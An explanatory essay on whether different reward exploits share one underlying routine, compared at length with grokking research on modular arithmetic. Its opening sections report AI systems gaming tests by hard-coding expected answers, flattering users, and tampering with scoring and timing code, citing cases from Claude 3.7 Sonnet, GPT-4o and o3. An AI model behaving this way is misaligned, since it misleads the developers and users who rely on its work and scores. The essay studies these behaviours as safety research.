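# Whether different reward exploits share a common structure that training could compress

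## What are reward exploits, and why compare them to grokking?

A reward exploit is a behaviour that earns an AI system a high reward in training without doing what its developers meant the reward to measure. Researchers also call it a reward hack, and call the general phenomenon reward hacking or specification gaming. Language models have learned to write code that returns the exact answers a test checks for, flatter the users who rate their replies, and alter the program that computes their score. Some researchers suspect that training could replace these seemingly unrelated tricks with one general routine, roughly "model the evaluator and satisfy it". The idea borrows from grokking, in which a small neural network that has memorised its training examples switches, late in training, to computing the rule behind them. Whether the comparison holds depends mostly on whether the exploits have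 enough in common for one routine to replace many of them.

### Rewards, graders and proxies

Developers train a chatbot in stages. They train a network to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good example responses, and then they apply reinforcement learning, the stage at which reward exploits arise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. The model writes responses to a prompt, and one or more reward signals rate each response. An update then adjusts the network to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This process repeats over many prompts. The reward is the rating, a number. The update does not depend on why a response earned its rating, so it strengthens whatever behavior produced a high rating, whether or not the work was good.

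The grader, or evaluator, is whatever assigns the reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort graders by where their judgements come from. Human raters can compare pairs of responses, and developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Another AI system can replace the human raters. For mathematics and programming, the grader is often a script that checks the final answer or runs tests.

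Developers want something like a correct, honest and useful answer, but graders can't measure that directly, so they measure a proxy that usually goes along with it. A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to include, and a thumbs-up records that a reply pleased someone. As Wang and colleagues point out, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will tend towards it.

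*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns the robot 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy reward ranks the two plans in the wrong order. If the owner also rewarded the bedroom and left out only the kitchen, no two plans would be ranked in the wrong order, so an incomplete reward does not always do harm.

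For the general definition, call a complete rule for how to act a policy. Write P(a) for the proxy reward that policy *a* earns on average, and T(a) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies *a* and *b* such that

P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

Moving from *a* to *b* raises the score and makes the outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that choose at random, any two rewards are hackable in this way unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem does not show that training will make such a move, and some imperfect proxies are safe when the set of policies is limited.

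### Three running examples

Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answers for known test inputs instead of solving the problem. Anthropic noticed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, and traced it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case in which Anthropic asked the model to speed up a program that fine-tunes neural networks. The model made the program seven times faster, then tried further changes that broke some of the tests on its gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts a network. It then made the tests pass by writing the expected gradient values into the code. According to Anthropic, the model typically resorted to special-casing after several honest attempts at a general solution had failed, and it often labelled the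 special case in a comment.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It had also tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, but users' approval is a weak check on a model that has learned to win approval.

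Grader manipulation means changing the grader or its inputs so that it reports success. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, documents several cases in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring function ran a reference solution on random inputs, ran o3's solution, checked that the outputs matched, and then scored o3's solution by its running time. o3 could read this function. In one attempt, its code fetched the reference solution's output and returned it, with a comment calling this a "cheating route". Later versions tampered with the time measurement so that the code could record any duration. METR counted these two exploits in 6 of 24 runs of the task, while the rate across HCAST, its broad set of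 autonomy tasks, was 0.7%. METR was testing the model before release, and the scores did not feed back into its training. The runs therefore show that o3 already had a tendency to manipulate graders, but not how it acquired that tendency.

The three exploits sometimes overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited failing tests to match its code, which is a form of grader manipulation, and o3 went from copying an answer to rigging a clock within a single attempt. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward process as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between tampering and other exploits imprecise. Sycophancy is less similar to the two coding exploits because it doesn't require files, tests or an earlier failed attempt.

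### Grokking and the four premises

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, describe grokking as sudden generalisation after prolonged overfitting. The standard demonstration uses modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Experimenters train a small network on some of the possible sums and hold back the rest. The network soon answers every training sum correctly but does badly on the others, because it has memorised a table of answers. Training continues for a long time with no apparent benefit, and then accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply. The network now computes answers using the rule, which covers all the sums more efficiently than the table.

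The comparison with reward exploits came up in a brief exchange on an AI safety forum. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Training first produces separate exploits, each tied to its own kind of task and grader.
2. These exploits have a common structure, so that part of the work is the same in all of them.
3. A routine that uses the common structure is cheaper for the network than the separate exploits put together.
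4. Training finds the cheaper routine and puts it in place of the separate exploits.

Premise 1 is plausible but not certain. A language model has read a great deal about tests, examiners and cheating before it receives any reward. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits by trial and error, with recent models, which often reason about the evaluation and then deliberately take the action that scores well. Such a model might have a general routine from the start, in which case grokking would be the wrong comparison.

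Premise 3 can fail even where premise 2 holds. A model can know that there is a grader to satisfy without knowing which variable stores the running time, or what a particular user believes about vaccines. If such details make up most of what a model must learn for each exploit, a general routine saves little. Premise 4 can fail because training may never reach a simpler solution, even if one exists. Prieto and colleagues note that grokking often fails to occur without regularisation, a family of techniques that push a network towards simpler solutions.

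The second premise, that different exploits share a common structure, is the one in real doubt, and the two premises after it depend on it. In the arithmetic experiments, the experimenters generate every example from one rule, so the only uncertainty is whether the network will find it. Reward exploits arise from whatever flaws different graders happen to have, so there is no such guarantee that they share a structure.

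Wang and colleagues argue that reward exploits share a common structure. They define a proxy gap, the difference between the true reward and the proxy reward for a given response, and treat wordiness, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering as different ways of exploiting it. They hypothesize that seemingly isolated hacks are instances of one general strategy of finding where the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. "Compression" here refers to how the grader reduces many human concerns to a single score, not to whether a network could compress its exploits.

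The proxy gap also cannot establish premise 2 by itself. By definition, every exploit uses a gap between score and goal, and this would be true even if exploits had no computation in common. A burglar can enter a house by stealing a key or breaking a window, but practicing one doesn't help with the other. Premise 2 requires a shared computation, meaning one internal procedure that produces several exploits, and the fact that all exploits fit one description is not evidence of that.

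Reward exploits seem to involve very different behaviors. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's opinion or framing regardless of the facts, and reward tampering as directly modifying the mechanism that computes the reward, for instance by replacing a checking function with one that always passes. Sycophancy requires some sensitivity to a person's views, while reward tampering requires access to a file and the skill to edit it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, lists four distinct mechanisms under reward hacking and advises against combining them into one rate. Even among coding exploits, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) separates those that manipulate the mechanics of a test from those that meet the letter of a requirement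 but defeat its purpose.

These classifications describe outward behaviour, however, and two behaviours in different classes could still come from one procedure inside the network. Experiments provide more direct evidence, but the results so far are mixed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports how well a detector trained on one exploit recognises another, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Between sycophancy and length bias, the padding of answers for graders that favour long ones, the scores were 0.75 to 0.77. When one of the two exploits was code gaming, they fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. Yet in the same work, training a model on code gaming alone also made it more sycophantic, which suggests that the two are related.

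### What turns on the answer

If the exploits are separate, developers can patch them one by one. Anthropic reduced special-casing through changes in training. It also recommended that users of its coding tools write instructions that stress general solutions, and monitor for unexpected edits to test files or comments that mention particular tests. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Neither company's remedy addresses the other's problem, but if the exploits are separate, it doesn't need to. An exploit that slips through would stay in settings like the one that produced it, so users would have no particular reason to distrust a model's medical advice because it games coding tests.

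If different exploits relied on a general routine for working out what the grader rewards, patching one exploit would leave that routine in place. Suppose a developer adds a check for hard-coded answers. The check blocks that exploit, but it also becomes part of the grader, and the routine can still work out what the new grader rewards. The routine would also carry over to graders not used in training, including the people and programs that supervise the model after release. This is why *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* ties the care that laboratories must take over loopholes in training to how far exploits generalise. One careless test suite could teach the model to exploit graders everywhere. However, a shared routine might also allow a single method to suppress exploits as different as flattery and rigged timers.

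Some exploits might share a structure that others lack. Special-casing and timer tampering might both use one routine for getting past automatic checks, while sycophancy comes from something else, such as a learned preference for agreeable wording. A developer who fixed the first two with a single change would then still have to address sycophancy.

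## Why could a network compress modular arithmetic?

A small network can replace a memorised table of sums with a rule because one rule produces every entry, and because storing a long table takes more of the network's weights than carrying out the rule. Researchers have identified the rule inside trained networks and measured part of the saving. Modular addition therefore gives a concrete standard for judging whether training could compress a set of reward exploits in the same way.

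### From a memorised table to a rule

Addition modulo p works like a clock face with p hours. With p = 5, 3 + 4 equals 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. Each of the two numbers can be any whole number from 0 to 4, so the full addition table has 25 entries.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used larger tables in *Grokking*, covering addition, subtraction, division and other operations modulo 97. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a random part of each table. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only after nearly a million steps.

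The delay was longer with smaller training sets. For one operation, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose roughly together.

### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon got every training sum right, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it got nearly all the others right too. They examined its weights and found that it represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. Rotation suits the task because a full turn leads back to the starting point, just as counting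 up to 113 leads back to 0.

The algorithm uses an angle ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It has four steps:

1. The input layer converts *a* and *b* into cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), the coordinates of two points on the circle.
2. The middle layers combine these coordinates into those of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
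3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct *c* gets the highest score.
4. The output layer adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

In the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. The candidate 2 therefore scores cos(0) = 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

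With 113 candidates, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depended on this computation. When they deleted the five frequencies from its output, it did worse than random guessing. When they deleted everything except those five, its error on unseen sums fell. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each using its own three or four frequencies. These results are much stronger evidence than the fact that one description fits all the answers, because they identify a computation that produces those answers.

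Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also follow its development during training. At regular intervals they removed the key frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. For the first 1,400 epochs it didn't use those frequencies, so it must have been memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400 it relied on them more and more, but it still did poorly on unseen sums because the memorised answers interfered. Test performance improved sharply only when those answers disappeared, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The sudden improvement was therefore the end of a gradual change inside the network. If reward exploits developed in a similar way, a model's exploits could keep looking separate for some time after a shared routine had begun to form.

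### Counting the saving

Description length, the amount of information needed to specify a behaviour, gives a first estimate of how much the rule saves. With p = 97 there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, and a training set of 30% contains about 2,800 of them. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes log₂(97) ≈ 6.6 bits to write down, so memorising the training answers takes about 18,600 bits. In Python, the rule is `(a+b)%97`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits, and it gives all 2,800 training answers and the other 6,600.

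Most tables cannot be compressed this way. Gromov (2023) points out in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that there are p^(p²) ways to fill in such a table, and that a network cannot grok the vast majority of them, since they include every table of random numbers. Specifying one of these tables for p = 97 takes about 62,000 bits, as many as listing every entry.

A network may not learn a rule even if the rule is short. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes only a few more characters of Python than addition. Within the training time they allowed, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Gromov reports the same failure in a simpler type of network. The figure of 64 bits is for a rule written in a programming language that already includes arithmetic. A network has to build each operation out of its weights, and a rule that is short on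 paper may be complicated to build or hard to reach through training. The same caution applies to "model the evaluator and satisfy it", which is short in English because English speakers already know what an evaluator is.

Finding the rule doesn't make the network smaller, either. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 weights both before and after it grokked, not counting those that encode the input symbols. If a network needs less of something to use the rule than to memorize the answers, it must be something other than the number of weights.

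### Why training prefers the cheaper solution

The leading explanation is that compression lets the network use smaller weights. Many developers train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pulls every weight towards zero.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the effect with a model that has only two weights. The model computes w₁a + w₂b and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at −1 and 1, and within about ten steps it fits the example with weights close to 0 and 2. Those weights double the second number, so the model would output 8 for 3 + 4. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example equally well, so weight decay alone drives the rest of training. Over a few hundred steps, it moves the weights to the smallest such pair, 1 and 1, which is ordinary addition. Weight decay leads to the right rule here only because the smallest weights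 are also the right ones. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", weight decay would have moved the model away from it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory of grokking. For each sum, a network gives every candidate answer a score, called a logit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a total loss:

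L = L_CE + (α/2)‖θ‖²

L_CE, the cross-entropy loss, is high when the network is wrong or unsure. θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce L_CE by becoming more confident, which requires larger logits and normally larger weights. The second term penalises larger weights, so training settles where the two effects balance.

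Suppose the network contains two circuits, parts that each carry out an identifiable computation. One has memorised the training answers and the other computes the rule. Both give correct answers on the training set, but one needs a smaller norm to produce a logit of a given size. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient. Training can still lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

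On this account, grokking requires both a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. Its slower learning produces the delay. The researchers tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how strongly each table influenced the output. With all three conditions present, test error fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell immediately when they let both tables develop at the same speed.

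The theory also explains why the size of the training set matters. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer to any new sum, so adding examples doesn't change its efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store each new answer, which requires a larger norm. Memorising is therefore more efficient for a very small training set, and computing the rule is more efficient for a large one. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. They expected it to be the same at any nonzero strength of weight decay, because it depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

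They derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real sums that nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric algorithm. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logits and the others did not. Individual runs varied a good deal, and the most efficient memorising networks beat the rule.
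- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on the full table until it was perfect and then continued training on a small part of it. If the part was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising and lost its ability to answer other sums. Accuracy dropped sharply around one particular size.
- **Independence from the strength of weight decay.** The drop came at the same size, and was equally deep, at every strength they tried.
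- **Semi-grokking.** Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Out of 200 runs, at least 6 clearly settled at middling test accuracy, with one of them at 83%. The theory allowed for this outcome but didn't strictly require it.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. The network had already learned the rule and no new task displaced it, but removing training examples was enough to make the rule less efficient than memorization. By analogy, a model with a general routine for satisfying graders might lose it if later training involved only one or two graders, provided the same pressures applied.

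The researchers ran their semi-grokking tests on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. This suggests that the rule is roughly as hard for a network to represent as a memorised table of somewhat fewer than 1,500 answers. At 6.8 bits per answer, that table would take up to about 10,000 bits, far more than eight characters of Python.

One earlier result is harder to reconcile with the theory. When Nanda and colleagues reduced p to 53, which left only about 840 training pairs, the network did not generalise at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suggested that a smaller table is easier to memorise, so the penalty must be stronger to favour the rule. Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of the penalty should affect how quickly the network switches circuits but not which one it ends up using. Both could be right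 if the weaker penalty would have worked eventually and the runs were too short to show it.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, although in other tests weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed. Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation, and the weights in his network began to grow just as it started to generalise. However, the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation.

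In 2025 Prieto and colleagues offered an explanation for this conflict. Once a network has all its training answers right, the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy loss is to multiply every logit by the same factor, which makes the network more confident without changing any answer. The logits grow until the computer's limited numerical precision rounds the remaining loss to exactly zero. The correct answers then provide no training signal, and learning stops before the network has found the rule. On this view, weight decay helps partly by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue.

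To test the idea, they replaced softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, with a version that avoids the rounding problem. Networks that had been stuck at chance on unseen sums modulo 113 now grokked without weight decay. The norm of their weights rose substantially as they grokked, so grokking does not require a shrinking norm.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm, and they argue that this refutes the explanations based on weight norm. Their evidence is weaker because they trained their networks partly to imitate the outputs of a network that had already grokked a similar task, so their networks could pick up the structure of the rule from it. With neither this training nor weight decay, their networks failed to grok within 15,000 steps.

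These findings count most against theories that tie generalisation to a particular range of norms. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had explained grokking by a difference in how training error and test error depend on the weight norm. By acting on that difference, they could induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on arithmetic. The norm does appear to matter in ordinary training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several methods of updating a network's weights on modular addition. With some methods, the networks fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Those networks kept a large amount of weight in directions that had no effect on the training answers. Weight decay normally removes this weight.

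The 2025 findings weaken the circuit efficiency explanation but don't rule it out. Efficiency compares two circuits that produce the same logits, so the rule can need a smaller norm than the alternative even while the total norm rises. But if nothing penalises the norm, this difference doesn't explain why training would favour the rule, so some other pressure must. Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent itself may favour some solutions over others without any explicit penalty. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other methods that do not use neural networks, and proposed that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Weight norm would then be one measure of complexity among several. The arithmetic experiments can't show whether language model training applies any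 comparable pressure.

### The features that made compression possible

In modular addition, every example follows the same exact rule. Once a network computes the rule, it needs no further information for any particular sum, so the residual, meaning what must still be specified for each case after the shared part is stated once, is zero. The rule can be fairly complicated. Power and colleagues found that a network could generalise on a table that used division when the second number was odd and subtraction when it was even. Training a network on several separate operations is a harder test of how much variety one computation can cover.

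In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 80% of an addition table but replaced a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. No rule can predict those answers, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and got no unseen sums right. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule and kept the random answers as well. With five times as much, it learned the rule and dropped the random answers, and with double that amount it failed to learn at all. A network can therefore learn a shared rule despite a non-zero residual, but it has to memorise the exceptions separately, and whether it keeps them depends on how strongly training pushes towards smaller weights.

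The rule's advantage over the table also grows with the number of examples, because each new sum modulo 97 adds 6.6 bits to the table and nothing to the rule. A hundred coding tasks might behave like this if they all had the same unprotected test file, since the method that works on the first would work on the rest, but they wouldn't if each grader had its own weakness.

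## What happens when one network learns several different rules?

A network that learns several arithmetic rules usually uses some of the same computation for them and keeps the rest separate. Some combinations of rules speed up learning, while others slow it down or block it. A language model in training is scored by many graders with different flaws, so reward exploits resemble a mixture of rules more than addition alone. Experiments on mixtures are therefore a better guide to whether training could merge exploits.

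### Moving trained parts from one rule to another

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested what different operations share by moving parts between networks. They trained a one-layer transformer on one operation in arithmetic modulo 97 until it grokked, copied part of it into a new network, froze that part, and trained the rest on a second operation. If the new network groks sooner than usual, what the first network learned is also useful for the second operation.

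They did this with two parts. The embedding is the input layer, which turns each number into a list of 128 values, such as the coordinates on a circle in the addition algorithm. The body is everything between the embedding and the output layer, and it combines the two encoded numbers. The two parts gave nearly opposite results:

| Operations | Frozen embedding | Frozen body |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Helps in both directions | Fails in both directions |
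| Addition and multiplication | Hurts in both directions | Helps in both directions |
| Subtraction and multiplication | Hurts in both directions | Fails in both directions |

Some of the unhelpful combinations prevented grokking even when the network trained on 90% of the table. Furuta and colleagues infer that the network encodes numbers in similar ways for addition and subtraction but combines them differently. They also infer that addition and multiplication need different encodings, though the network combines the encoded numbers in similar ways.

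The failures with subtraction are weak evidence for this. A new network given the frozen body of a subtraction network did not learn even subtraction. Such a body may work only with the embedding that developed alongside it, so its failure on addition doesn't show that the two algorithms differ. The embedding results are more informative because they can be compared with results from random embeddings. Networks with embeddings frozen at random values still grokked all three operations, so an embedding learned for multiplication is worse for addition than a random one.

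### One algorithm under different labels

Number theory explains how addition and multiplication could share a body but not an embedding. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same as adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every nonzero number:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Mathematicians call 3 a generator here, and the exponent that gives a number is its discrete logarithm. We can multiply 2 by 4 by adding their exponents, which are also 2 and 4. The sum is 6, and 3⁶ is 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The exponents wrap around at 6. For 5 × 6, the exponents are 5 and 3, which add up to 8, or 2 after wrapping, and 3² is 2.

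A body that adds by rotation can therefore also multiply, as long as the embedding places each number on the circle according to its exponent and the output layer converts the resulting exponent back into a number. For addition modulo 7, the numbers go around the circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. For multiplication, the nonzero numbers go around in the order 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. This relabelling can't be learned from the addition table, so a network that has learned addition still has to learn it.

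Trained networks do appear to learn it. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, trained networks on multiplication modulo 97 and found that the weights formed regular waves, as they do in addition networks, when sorted by discrete logarithm. Furuta and colleagues had kept the numbers in their usual order and found every frequency about equally strong, which made multiplication seem to need a different kind of encoding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, compared the two orderings on a transformer trained modulo 113. In the usual order, none of the 512 neurons in its middle layer responded mainly to a single frequency. In discrete-log order, 496 of them did, and the embedding used just four main frequencies. About 80% of networks with different random starting weights showed this pattern. These studies examined patterns in weights and activations and did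 not run deletion tests like those Nanda and colleagues ran on addition, but their results fit well with the successful transfer of frozen bodies.

Exploits could also share an algorithm that researchers fail to see. Researchers disagreed about multiplication in these networks until they used the discrete logarithm, which was standard mathematics long before anyone trained the networks. Researchers have no comparable theory for translating a timer exploit into a flattering reply. If an analysis of a model's internals finds no common pattern in the two, a poor choice of coordinates might be the reason.

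The relabelling causes difficulty when one network has to support the arrangements for both addition and multiplication. It doesn't hinder a network that learns only multiplication, because even addition requires a network to discover how to arrange the number symbols. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers took fewer steps on average to grok multiplication modulo 97 (35,200) than addition (50,800).

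Even two copies of the same rule may not merge completely. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained each transformer on addition modulo 113 in two artificial languages. The languages shared no number symbols, and no example mixed them. Answers in both languages varied along nearly the same few directions of the activation space. But the directions for the same number in the two languages were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015, where 1 means identical directions.

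This happens because addition does not determine which number is which. Modulo 5, doubling every number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true. Modulo 113, 12,656 relabellings leave the addition table correct, so training on addition does not push the network to match the two languages number by number. Riemenschneider and Frank then added a second task, choosing the larger of two numbers. Only the original labels satisfy both tasks, and the average similarity rose to 0.843. New skills learned in one language also carried over to the other much better when they involved numbers whose identity the training tasks had determined.

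A language model might similarly use one procedure for two graders but represent what each grader rewards in unrelated ways. Getting better at exploiting one grader might then not help it exploit the other. The two representations would be more likely to be related if another task involved both graders, such as a prompt where one answer had to satisfy both a test suite and a user.

### Which mixtures help and which interfere

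Furuta and colleagues also tested polynomials, formulas built from sums and products of *a* and *b*. Some were hard to learn alone. Networks trained on 30% of the table got only 3.1% of unseen cases right on 2a + b and 6.1% on ab + b. With the same amount of data, networks grokked 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b when given a frozen embedding from a network trained on addition, and ab ± b when given a frozen body from one trained on multiplication. These formulas are close to the operations that supplied the parts. For example, ab + b equals (a + 1) × b.

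Frozen parts were much less useful for formulas with squares and cubes. Without any frozen parts, a network could grok (a + b)³ after training on 30% of the table. The researchers tried six frozen parts on this formula, an embedding and a body from each of the three basic operations. The network still needed only 30% with the addition embedding, but it needed 60% with the subtraction embedding. The other four parts prevented grokking at every training size tested. One of those four was the addition body, even though the formula is addition followed by cubing.

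Frozen parts are a more severe test than joint training, in which a network can adjust all its weights to suit every task. When Furuta and colleagues trained networks jointly on addition, subtraction and multiplication, all three eventually grokked, which the researchers call co-grokking. Each operation grokked alone from 30% of its table, but the mixture needed a larger share. Multiplication improved more slowly than the other two, possibly because the encodings conflicted. The trained embedding contained features typical of each operation. Addition and subtraction produced the same pattern of output scores, which they had not done in separate networks, while multiplication kept some features of its own.

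Other mixtures made hard formulas easier to learn. Networks trained only on a² + ab + b² needed 80% of the table to grok. Also training them on a² + b² and (a + b)² helped them generalise from 30%. The hard formula is half the sum of the two easier ones, so a network that computes both already has nearly everything it needs, although Furuta and colleagues did not establish that it combines them in this way. Adding (a + b)³ to the training of a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b also raised accuracy on the harder formula, but it levelled off below 100%.

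These results don't support a general rule that similar tasks help each other. Each experiment used three random starts, and the results can depend on details such as the modulus. For example, networks grokked a³ + ab modulo 97 when they had enough data, but they did not grok it modulo 59 or 113.

Doshi and colleagues propose a more precise boundary. They conjecture that ordinary training succeeds on formulas of the form

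h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) modulo p,

where g₁ and g₂ relabel the inputs and h relabels the answer. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms for g₁ and g₂ and an exponential for h. So do a² + b² and (a + b)³. Formulas outside this class, such as a³ + ab² + b, generally failed in their experiments. The boundary isn't exact, since Furuta and colleagues got a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab to grok with 80% and 90% of the table. Still, on this account most of what these networks can learn is addition under one set of labels or another.

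Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand that could compute the harder formulas, using a separate multiplication module for each term and an addition module to combine the results. If it was wide enough, it could handle arbitrary polynomials, including ones that networks had failed to learn through training. Ordinary training can therefore miss a solution that reuses simple parts.

A network trained on several rules at once also learns them at different times. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned addition, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 97, with a separate output layer for each. It grokked them at steps 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500 respectively. Each took fewer than 5,000 steps when trained alone. Differences in the training set-up might explain some of that gap, but they don't affect the order in which the tasks grokked,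 which was observed within a single network.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found staggered learning without a neural network. They used kernel machines, which predict the answer to a new input from its similarity to training examples. Their algorithm fits the training examples exactly, works out which input features affect the predictions most, gives those features more weight and repeats. They trained one machine on both a + b and a² + b² modulo 61, using 80% of the pairs and an extra input to indicate the task. Test accuracy rose in two separate jumps, one for each task, even though the tasks shared outputs and feature weights and a² + b² is only addition after squaring each input.

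If training did merge reward exploits, it might also do so one at a time. A model might use a general routine to exploit test suites while still using separate methods on human raters. Testing the model once, partway through training, could not show whether the two would later merge.

### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models offer a more realistic case because they learn arithmetic along with many other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To find the components that mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to account for most of the arithmetic.

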